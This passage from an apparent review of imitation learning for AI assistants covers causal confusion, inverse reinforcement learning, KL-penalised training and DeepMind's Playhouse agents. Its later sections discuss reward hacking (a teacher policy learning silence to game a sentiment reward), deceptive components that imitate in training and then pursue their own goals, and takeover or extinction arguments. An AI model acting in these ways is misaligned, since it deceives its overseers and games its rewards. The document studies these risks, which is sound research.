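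However, ε in this second bound measures errors in the learner's own situations, where 0.01 may be much harder to reach. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly with *T*, and the demonstrator has to be available for all of them. Ross and colleagues got good results in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where a person and a planning program, respectively, could show what to do in the learner's situations. With old chat logs, the original demonstrator is usually unavailable.

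For years the *T*² bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap disappears under assumptions that look fairly ordinary. The older bound comes from counting errors step by step, while the newer analysis uses the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in a trajectory. Until they first disagree, they take the same actions in the same situations, so it makes no difference which one is acting. If the total reward lies between 0 and *R*, the clone loses at most *R* times the probability of a disagreement.

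This doesn't contradict the 37 errors. With ε fixed at 0.01, the chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is still 63%. The point is that ε doesn't stay fixed. If one network handles every step, a longer recording contains more evidence about that network. For *n* recordings and *K* candidate policies, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\text{demonstrator}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2K/\delta)}{n}$$

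and *T* appears nowhere. The same number of recordings of 1,000-step tasks would push the guaranteed error per step down to about a tenth of what it was. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, length drops out completely. If every step can earn up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the loss grows with *T* instead of *T*².

But the formula assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, that the steps share parameters, and that cloning maximises log-probability, as language-model training does. It also assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator varies, the loss shrinks only as 1/√*n*, and the number of recordings needed can again grow with *T*². Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues prove that asking the demonstrator for corrections cannot beat cloning in general, which is surprising given DAgger's reputation.

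In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the tasks got longer. Results for simplified text generation were similar but less clear-cut. The demonstrators in the two control tasks were themselves networks trained by reinforcement learning, so another network could plausibly copy them. A person fits the first assumption less well, especially one who acts on facts the learner never receives.

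### Demonstrators who know more than the learner

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem to a choice between two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The demonstrator knows where it is and always opens the right box, but the recordings don't show what the demonstrator knew. A model trained on them correctly learns that people in the recordings open each box half the time and always find the prize.

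Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random and then predicts the contents. In the recordings, opening box 1 was perfect evidence that the prize was there, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opened 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

That calculation is right if the demonstrator made the choice. If the model made it, the choice carries no information about the prize, and the probability should stay at ½. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for the error of treating the model's own choice as evidence. They correct it by treating the model's actions as interventions, written do(*a*), so that the model learns from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

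When choices repeat, the error can compound. A second example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a clone plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any one other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But the clone also counts its own choice as evidence, which multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double overall.

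Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds each. Two of the three clones settled on a wrong machine, and one of those played it in 19 rounds and won five times. When the model did not treat its own choices as evidence, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Language models learn from text written by people who knew things the text doesn't show. A human assistant who writes "Done, it's on this Thursday" without asking may have remembered last week's conversation. A model that copies the sentence makes the same claim without that knowledge. The claim then becomes part of the conversation the model continues, and because people in the training data mostly had grounds for such claims, the model may treat its own claim as true. It could then book a train for the wrong week based on something it made up.

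Ortega and colleagues don't measure how often this happens in a language model. They expect little harm when the conversation reveals the missing facts and much more when it is ambiguous. They also point out that training on text written by models would reinforce the models' errors.

The proposed fix looks like DAgger. The learner acts, its action goes into the history, and a demonstrator who still knows where the prize is says what they would have done. Training then makes the demonstrator's answer more probable after that history. But DAgger does little for a clone that already predicts the demonstrator perfectly, whereas this bias remains however large the model or the dataset.

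Recordings alone can't provide the correction. If the learner opens box 2 and the recording has box 1, the recording can't continue. Switching to another recording, in which somebody opened box 2, doesn't help, because in that one the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and concluded that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". (Anthropic's experiments, the last of the cases, bear on this.)

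A policy that opens boxes itself and is rewarded for finding prizes will find frogs half the time, so it can learn that its own picks are not evidence of where the prize is. A policy rewarded for predicting the record never learns this, because the record contains no frogs.

### The wrong cue

Giving the learner more information can make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the recorded driver's braking almost perfectly. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake. With the dashboard masked, the same network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

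Even without a brake indicator light to copy, a learner that can see its own last action may learn to repeat it. Suppose that in 100 recorded steps a driver switches between braking and not braking four times. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver 96% of the time, but if it starts out not braking, it never brakes.

de Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's results from a realistic driving game, in which one network saw the car's past positions and an identical one didn't:

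| Input | Perplexity on unseen recordings (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The network that predicted the human better drove worse on every measure. The collision counts vary a lot, but the difference in distance is large. The perplexity results are worrying for anyone training on records, because they show that the natural check, testing a clone on unseen recordings, picks the wrong network here. This happens because the misleading cue is just as reliable in the unseen recordings as in the training set.

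Finding the real causes requires breaking the link between the cue and the action. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then tested different subsets, either by letting the network act and keeping the subsets that earned more reward, or by asking the demonstrator about situations where the subsets led to different actions. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the inputs that mattered. In the video game Pong, where they had printed the previous action on the screen as a number, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. Querying the demonstrator required far fewer answers than DAgger on the simple tasks, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

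Later fixes need less interaction but are narrower. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, but only because the misleading cue, the previous action, is known in advance. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) is pessimistic about the whole line of work because each instance has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one transfers to another. Its examples include recent general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. The same review notes that some researchers regard the problem as ordinary distribution shift. For a developer, the label matters less than the fact that more recordings of the same kind don't remove the problem.

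A chat assistant can learn the same shortcut, because its context always includes its own earlier replies. It might learn to ask a second clarifying question mainly because it asked a first. Learning a reward instead of a policy doesn't solve the problem either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes robot experiments in which reward models learned the wrong cues even when trained on large numbers of human comparisons.

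### Behaviour that fits many preferences

Even when a learner has found the right cues, the demonstrator's behaviour may not reveal what the demonstrator wanted. This matters little if the inferred reward is only a tool for imitation, but it is a serious problem if the assistant is meant to pursue its principal's preferences in new situations.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell (2000), describes all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them. Under that reward, deleting the calendar is as good as asking "Which week?" Early methods dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a usable answer, but choosing the widest margin is a convention, and the recordings contain no evidence for it.

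*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the harmless part of the ambiguity from the rest. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. The harmful part arises because behavior in one environment may never show which of two explanations is right. Suppose an assistant always books the 9 o'clock slot, when the quiet room is also free. The user may like mornings or quiet. In an office where the quiet room is free only at 3, the next booking would show which.

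Observing an agent in different environments can make its reward easier to identify. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, for a maximum-entropy agent, two sufficiently different environments or two different discount factors are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise requires at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. It also gives a weaker condition for learning a reward that produces good behaviour in new environments, even if some ambiguity about the reward remains.

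These results assume that the observer knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair, a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the result, *p*(*R*). Define −*p* as the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

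$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A person who competently pursues *R* behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and reliably picks the worst option. Three such pairs fit an assistant who always asks which week:

| Assumed planner | Assumed reward for asking (guessing = 0) | What a policy trained to maximise that reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | +1 | Always asks |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | Never asks |
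| Asks whatever the reward | 0 | Anything |

Changing the office doesn't help distinguish the first two pairs, because they give the same behavior in every environment. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The second pair is only two minus signs longer than the first. Degenerate pairs, such as the third, are among the simplest that fit the behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are simpler than any realistic account of human biases, which has to spell out the biases. They admit that simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible answer is shortest. With no assumptions about the planner, an assistant that acts on its best guess could still incur at least half of the worst possible loss.

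Developers rule out the second row by assuming that people mostly try to get what they want and often succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, one that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. They add that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree in those judgments, so people must share many such assumptions, which a developer could try to write down.

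The usual assumption is that people choose noisily but sensibly. Suppose a user prefers a morning slot to an afternoon one by *d* units of value and chooses with care *c*. In the Boltzmann model, which Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list among the three most common, the probability of choosing the morning is

$$P(\text{morning}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-cd}}$$

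If *cd* = 1, the user picks the morning 73% of the time. A strong preference with careless choice (*d* = 10, *c* = 0.1) and a faint preference with careful choice (*d* = 0.1, *c* = 10) fit that rate equally well. Suppose that getting a morning slot means moving someone else's meeting, which counts as a loss of 1 unit on the same scale as *d*. Moving the meeting is well worth it if the user's preference is strong, but not if it is faint. The weight of 1.39 for asking, in the earlier example of inverse reinforcement learning, depended on an unstated assumption that *c* = 1.

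If *c* is wrong but constant, the damage is limited, because every inferred preference shrinks or grows by the same factor. But people aren't equally careful about everything. Suppose the user picks a flight in a hurry (*c* = 0.1) and takes the safer airline 73% of the time, then picks a lunch at leisure (*c* = 10) and takes the soup 88% of the time. The true difference in value is 10 for the flights and 0.2 for the lunches. An observer who assumes the same care for both concludes that the soup matters twice as much as the airline.

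Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong models of a person still lead to the right reward, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a longer treatment. If the aim is to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of *c*. If the aim is only to identify the best action in each situation, it also tolerates other kinds of noise, as long as the best action remains the most common one. The model in which people always choose optimally tolerates no error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward passes a chosen threshold.

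People's errors are also systematic. If a user keeps accepting 8 a.m. meetings and regretting them, a model that allows only for random errors will infer that the user loves 8 a.m. meetings, and each further acceptance will strengthen that inference. Building specific biases into the model helps, but only with the biases its designers thought to include. Armstrong and Mindermann, for example, cite work that infers a person's preferences together with their short-sightedness.

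Another approach is to keep the assistant uncertain about the reward and let the person help resolve that uncertainty, as in the assistance games behind AssistanceZero. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that even with this approach, the reward remains ambiguous if there is only one task, and proposes observing a person across several tasks.

### Tasks nobody can demonstrate

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a proof that no one has found, or a repair to a program too large for anyone to understand. The guarantees above don't remove this limit. Foster and colleagues bound how far the clone falls behind the demonstrator, but they don't assume that the demonstrator performs well, so the clone can perform poorly even when the bound holds.

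A learner can do slightly better than its demonstrators. Given demonstrations from an assistant who asks 80% of the time, the exact-match reward produced a policy that always asks. If asking is right, the policy is more reliable than the person. A learner can also improve on many demonstrators if their mistakes differ. But in both cases it selects from what people already do, so it won't find an action that none of them would take.

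Developers who want more than that usually start from an imitator and continue with reinforcement learning. Since the reward is only a proxy, they add a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]$$

where π is the new policy and π₀ the imitator. If the new policy often does something the imitator almost never does, the penalty is large. The hope is that whatever the reward gets wrong, the policy will go on behaving more or less like a person.

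Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this hope rests on confusing a person with a prediction of that person. Suppose a demonstrator would never delete a user's calendar, but no recording covers the current situation. A careful imitator can't rule out deletion, so it assigns deletion a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. A policy that always deletes the calendar then has a divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

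Reinforcement learning will make deletion more likely if the reward favours it. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the imitator's probabilities by exp(*r*/β), then rescales them to sum to 1. If deletion earns 1 more unit of reward than everything else and β is 0.1, its multiplier is about 22,000 times larger than that of any other action, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%.

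Their theorem proves this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. One explanation of a demonstrator is "behaves like this person". Another is "behaves like this person until some event *E* has happened, then does whatever maximises the reward". Until *E* happens, both fit the data equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the weight it gives the first. A policy that follows the second explanation therefore incurs a total penalty of about log 1,000,000 ≈ 14, however long it acts.

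The bound doesn't depend on how decent the demonstrator was. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, they used Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and the policy being trained played a teacher. The policy earned more reward when a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. They capped the policy's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation.

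With divergence capped at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the sentiment model gives an empty reply 0.5, a safe, neutral score. Most of the divergence came early, when the policy started the silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With a cap of 10, it did the same thing less consistently. A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly answer students with silence in even that share of real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the cap-20 teacher 89% of the time.

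This evidence is modest because it comes from six usable training runs with a crude reward, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophic failure. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested, since silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal. But it shows that a policy can stay within a fairly tight limit on divergence while behaving quite unlike the people the imitator learned from. A practical lesson is to monitor the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token. In longer conversations under the same total cap, the average per token fell, but silence became no rarer, and with a cap of 20 it became more common.

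Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator for the penalty. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose there are two models left:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which week | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Guess the week | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Delete the calendar | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
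| Ask a human for help | – | – | 0.20 |

The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the set includes the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy close to this imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator. The imitator also asks for help less often over time.

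Nobody has built one for a language model. The exact version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small collection of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. The approach also needs people to be available, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a system capable of more.

### Whether a pure imitator is safe

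If the danger comes from reinforcement learning, a developer could train the system only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that such a system would probably not cause human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept humanity's extinction. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and imitation training works by removing the differences between the system and people.

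Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, several of them from well-known writers on AI risk. Three concern something goal-directed arising inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions would predict better if it controlled more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component has only ever influenced a computation that ends when the prediction is output. The simplest account of its own effects ends there too, so it has no reason to make plans about the world. Yudkowsky later argued that a system able to imitate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that a planning routine inside an imitator only produces a plan, and nothing connects that plan to the world. Besides, the imitator only needs to reproduce the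 somewhat lazy planning that people do.

The hardest of the three arguments to dismiss adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A component with its own goal might imitate faithfully during training, so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue that goal after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that the component would need beliefs about training and release that it has no reason to form for the task. They also argue that the component would be useless during training, because it would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating, and that training would tend to replace it with a part that always approves. They concede that the second argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network shares its parameters.

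According to the other arguments, the simplest explanation of the data might be something other than a human. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter respond that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and almost none of it looks optimal. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that believes it is the superintelligence in a story and plays the part. But the story's human author wouldn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation wouldn't contain a plan that works. Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are producing its data in order to slip in a harmful "mistake" later. Cohen and Hutter think this hypothesis always loses to a simpler one that predicts the same data without the beings.

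Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter also wrote the paper on the KL penalty, in which imitators assign some probability to actions no human would take. This is consistent with their other position because a pure imitator samples from its predictions, so it takes a one-in-a-million action about once in a million tries, whereas reinforcement learning searches for such actions if they increase reward.

Their case for pure imitation seems fairly strong on the question of extinction, but it has limits. It assumes that an advanced imitator imitates well, but hidden knowledge and misleading cues may make one imitate badly in situations its data didn't cover. It also relies on what individual humans have done, and no individual has ever run as thousands of fast copies. An assistant also needs to do more than avoid causing extinction. People flatter, cut corners and mislead their employers, and a perfect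 imitator of people would do the same. Most importantly, the argument doesn't apply to today's leading assistants, because their developers add reinforcement learning after the imitation.

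## DeepMind's Playhouse: replaying recorded requests to an agent

Between 2020 and 2022, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of agents that also learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The agents fetched toys and answered questions in a simulated house. The team had recorded people making requests and people carrying them out, and at first trained one network to play both parts.

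### The room and the two roles

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Playroom, a single L-shaped room with a new random selection of toys and furniture in each episode. Two paid participants sat apart, each controlling a simple robot that could move, look around, pick things up and send typed messages. The "setter" played the principal and made a request, which the "solver", playing the agent, carried out. They swapped roles every half hour.

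The setter saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a modifier such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". After looking around the room, the setter typed a request that fitted the prompt and watched the solver. The setter ended the episode when the solver succeeded or obviously failed; otherwise it ended after two minutes. There were only 24 basic prompts, but people chose their own words, so the 610,608 episodes contain 320,144 different setter messages. The recordings total a little over a year of play.

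Many requests were vague. One setter, who was probably looking at a red toy aeroplane, asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table, and the team counted this as a success. The recording doesn't show whether the setter cared which object the solver lifted.

The team started from recordings because people can't usefully rate an untrained agent. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a rater has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success.

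### The 2020 training method

The full method had five parts.

1. **Cloning both roles.** One network learned to predict the next mouse movement, key press or word of both setters and solvers. It received a prompt only when it was playing the setter, so it could tell the roles apart.
2. **Extra prediction tasks.** The network also learned to judge whether an instruction and an image came from the same episode, and whether a particular object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. A setter typically sent one message per episode, so cloning alone gave the network little practice at connecting words with objects.
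3. **A classifier-based reward.** This was a version of the adversarial imitation described earlier, in which the solver earned more reward when its view looked more like a human solver's. The classifier received about one second of that view, together with the instruction, but not the actions, which cloning already covered.
4. **Practice between two copies.** One copy of the network received a random prompt and made a request, and another copy tried to carry it out. Only the solver learned from the classifier's reward.
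5. **Setter replay.** Early in training, the setter copy often asked for impossible things. In half of the practice episodes, the software therefore restored a room from the recordings and replayed the human setter's movements and words step by step, while the new solver acted freely.

The classifier did learn something about the requests. In one episode, the setter asked the solver to put a white robot on the bed, and the reward rose when the solver found the robot and again when it put the robot on the bed. When the team changed the robot's colour in the request to one that was not in the room and rescored the same episode, most of the reward disappeared.

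But the classifier couldn't train an agent from scratch. In a simpler test, the agent had to put a named object on a bed and could learn from 40,498 successful human episodes. With the classifier's reward alone, it never improved on its random starting behaviour. With cloning alone, it put objects on the bed but seemed to pick them at random. The two together worked reasonably well, and adding the extra prediction tasks gave the best result.

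### What each part added

To compare versions of the full agent, the team replayed requests from unseen recordings and asked people to judge videos of the solvers.

| Training | Success, as judged by people |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 20% |
| Cloning and extra prediction tasks | 37% |
| The same, with the classifier's reward and a learned setter | 47% |
| The same, with setter replay in half of the practice episodes | 57% |
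| Human solvers | over 90% |

With live human setters, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time. Each percentage has a margin of error of about one point, which reflects only the choice of episodes. The team trained each version twice and kept the better run, so luck in training could account for some of the ten-point gains from the classifier and from replay.

Tests scored by software suggest that the classifier's reward and replay helped with different things. The classifier's reward raised success at lifting a named object from 55% to 76%, and replay added only three points. On questions about whether an object was in the room, the classifier's reward lowered accuracy from 69% to 61%, and replay raised it to 72%. One likely reason is that human setters asked better questions. A solver can't learn much from a question about the colour of an object that isn't there. When learned setters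 mentioned an object and its colour, the object was in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for people.

The agents trained with the classifier's reward were better than the clones at the tasks but worse at predicting what unseen human solvers did next. The driving networks described earlier showed the same pattern.

Each doubling of the training data, from 34,000 episodes to 548,000, raised the software-scored results by about the same amount. On instructions, the gains were larger with the classifier's reward than without it. The agents could also combine what they had learned. When Abramson and colleagues removed every episode containing an orange duck, the trained agent still handled orange ducks almost as well as one trained on all the data.

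### What a recorded setter cannot do

A replayed setter says and does the same things whatever the new solver does. Suppose a room contains a white ball and a red ball, and the setter types, "Put the ball in the box." A solver that guesses is right half the time. Asking "Which one?" costs a small delay, *c*, but a live setter will answer. If success is worth 1, the expected rewards are:

| | Guess | Ask first |
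|---|---|---|
| Live setter | ½ | 1 − *c* |
| Replayed setter | ½ | ½ − *c* |

Asking is better with a live setter as long as *c* is below ½. A replayed setter can't answer, so a solver that asks wastes time and still has to guess. Training on task success with replayed requests would therefore teach an agent to guess, even if the people in the recordings would happily have answered. A policy cloned from solvers who asked questions might start out asking them, and replay would then train it to stop.

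Requests can also come at the wrong time. In longer episodes with several requests, the recorded setter makes the next request when the *recorded* solver finished, so a slower solver gets interrupted and a faster one has to wait. A recorded correction such as "No, the other one" may also reach a solver that had picked the right object.

Because of this problem, Abramson and colleagues left two prompts out of their replayed tests: "hand me", which needs the setter to take the object, and "do two things in a row". A replayed setter could also get in the solver's way by disturbing objects, though they say this was rare. The success rate was slightly higher with live setters (59%) than with replayed ones (57%), and they suggest this was because live setters could keep out of the way.

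For most Playroom requests, though, replay works well, because once the setter has asked for something, such as lifting a teddy bear, the solver can do the rest alone. Only the setter's behavior is replayed, while the room is simulated again and responds to what the new solver does. If the new solver bumps into a lamp that the recorded solver left alone, the lamp falls over. This is a large advantage over replaying a chat, which can break down after a single reply, as in the meeting example.

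### The 2021 agent: imitation alone

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), by many of the same researchers, describes their next agent, the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), which was simpler to train. Its environment, the Playhouse, had several rooms. Each episode lasted five minutes and contained about four requests. The data totaled 2.94 years of play.

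The team dropped the classifier's reward, setter replay and the learned setter, and trained MIA only on the solver's side of the recordings. They still used cloning and the task of matching images with language, but stopped using the simulator's hidden information about which objects were in view. MIA also planned eight small movements at a time instead of one, which improved its performance considerably.

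MIA succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the human solvers' rate. The paper's abstract gives 75% as MIA's own success rate, but the body of the paper and a summary of the work, *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), both give the lower figure. MIA's success rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 59%, because the rooms and requests had changed and the setters now judged success themselves.

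A comparison on the old Playroom data is fairer. MIA beat the 2020 agent trained with cloning and extra prediction tasks by an average of 20% across the software-scored tests. Adding the classifier's reward and replay had raised that agent's average by 28%. A better network therefore seems to have provided much of the improvement that the more complicated training had added.

The team trained networks with 5, 16, 56 and 121 million parameters, and varied the amount of data from a sixteenth of the recordings to all of them. People judged the agents more successful as network size or the amount of data increased. The loss on unseen recordings fell with more data but hardly changed with network size. Stopping training when that loss was lowest, a standard precaution against memorising the data, made the agents worse in every case.

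MIA needed a small amount of new data to learn new words. It learned to "clear" a surface from about an hour of demonstrations, and to deal with a drum, an object missing from the original data, from less than 12 hours. It also asked clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous, presumably because human solvers had done so.

### The 2022 agent: learning from human judgements

An agent trained to imitate people copies their clumsiness and lapses of attention along with their skill. To avoid this, the team asked people to judge what agents did and used the judgements as a reward. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, describes how raters watched recorded episodes and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

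Raters didn't compare two episodes, because two five-minute episodes with different rooms and requests have too little in common. The team instead compared moments within one episode. A reward model gave a score *U* to everything that had happened up to a given moment. If there were only positive marks between times *t* and *t′*, training pushed the later score above the earlier one by raising

$$\log \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t'}) - U(x_{\le t})\big)$$

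where σ turns the difference into a probability. With only negative marks, training pushed the scores the other way. The reward for each step was then the change in score:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

If picking up the right duck raises the model's score by 1 and dropping it lowers the score by 1, an agent that picks it up, drops it and picks it up again earns 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as for picking it up once. The agent gains nothing by repeating this, as long as each drop lowers the score by as much as the pick-up raised it.

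For reinforcement learning, the team returned to setter replay, this time as the main method. The software restored a recorded Playhouse and replayed the setter's actions, the new solver acted, and the reward model scored the solver. The agent started as a clone and kept training on human recordings. The reward rose about as much on held-out episodes as on training episodes, so the agent was not just memorising the replayed requests.

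In live tests, the new agent succeeded 89% of the time. The paper gives this as 92% of the human rate in some places and 93% in others. The agent was also faster than the clone. The gains were larger for physical tasks than for questions.

The new agent, with 71 million parameters, beat a clone with 165 million. Larger agents did better across four sizes, from 5 to 165 million parameters, and reinforcement learning beat cloning at each size. The source of the reward mattered more than the algorithm. Agents trained on exact, software-checked rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but badly on requests from people.

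Human judgements could also make the agent better than its demonstrators. For tower building, the team twice collected episodes, had people mark them, and trained the agent again. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports a success rate of 28% for the clone, 57% after one round and 72% after two, compared with 61% for human players. This was only one type of task, and the two rounds needed about 121,000 new episodes.

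Raters tend to mark what they can see at that moment, so an agent trained on this reward may learn to avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, the raters' instructions counted knocking over other objects as a mistake, which could discourage an agent from clearing a path. As with paid comparisons of chat replies, the team also expected to need new marks as the agent changed.

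During replay, the agent still couldn't get an answer to a clarifying question. The new reward helped a little, because raters marked relevant questions as progress and the agent could earn reward for asking them. But it couldn't practise using the answers. The team also had to add a penalty to keep the agent's decisions about when to speak close to the clone's, and no other part of the policy needed one. The team gives no reason, but a plausible one seems to be that the recorded human never responded to what the agent said.

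As an alternative to replay, the team trained a setter that could respond. They trained it by cloning human setters, then froze it and used it in place of the recordings. Solvers trained with it did as well as those trained by replay in live tests and on easier recorded requests, but worse on difficult ones. A learned setter has to make requests that are coherent, possible and varied, which recordings of people already provide. Later researchers have tried to build simulated users that both make varied requests and respond to the agent.

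### SIMA 2 and after

DeepMind's later agents kept the recording method but used the recorded setter much less. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, that plays many commercial video games. The Playhouse is still one of its training environments. Some of its data still comes from a setter giving live instructions to a solver, so that the instruction comes before the action and helps cause it. In its other recordings, players describe their actions afterwards, and those descriptions may not match what they intended at the time.

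SIMA 2 also learns by imitation first, but its reinforcement learning replaces the replayed setter with a saved game state, a written instruction and a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. Recordings of play contain little reasoning or conversation, so a Gemini model added some to a small set of good examples. In unfamiliar games, Gemini can do both of the principal's jobs, setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to human players on many tasks.

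By October 2026, DeepMind had a team of agents that could finish a long game without being trained specifically for it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose coding agents a single instruction to defeat the game's final dragon. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters and divided the work through the game's chat. They won after 27 hours and 605 deaths, and the researchers watching never had to intervene.

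## AssistanceZero: planning with a learned model of the human

AssistanceZero, a method from the University of California, Berkeley, trains an assistant to help a person without being told their full goal. The Gemini agents could beat Minecraft from a single instruction because it stated the whole goal, but someone building a house in the same game may never describe the house they have in mind. The assistant has to work out the design from what the person builds and start helping before it is sure. It practises with a simulated person who, unlike the recorded setters in the Playhouse, responds to what it does.

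### A game with a hidden goal

The underlying model is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it under the name in the paper's title. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*_human, *a*_assistant; θ). Here θ is the human's goal, which only the human can observe. The assistant starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible goal, and updates it as the human acts.

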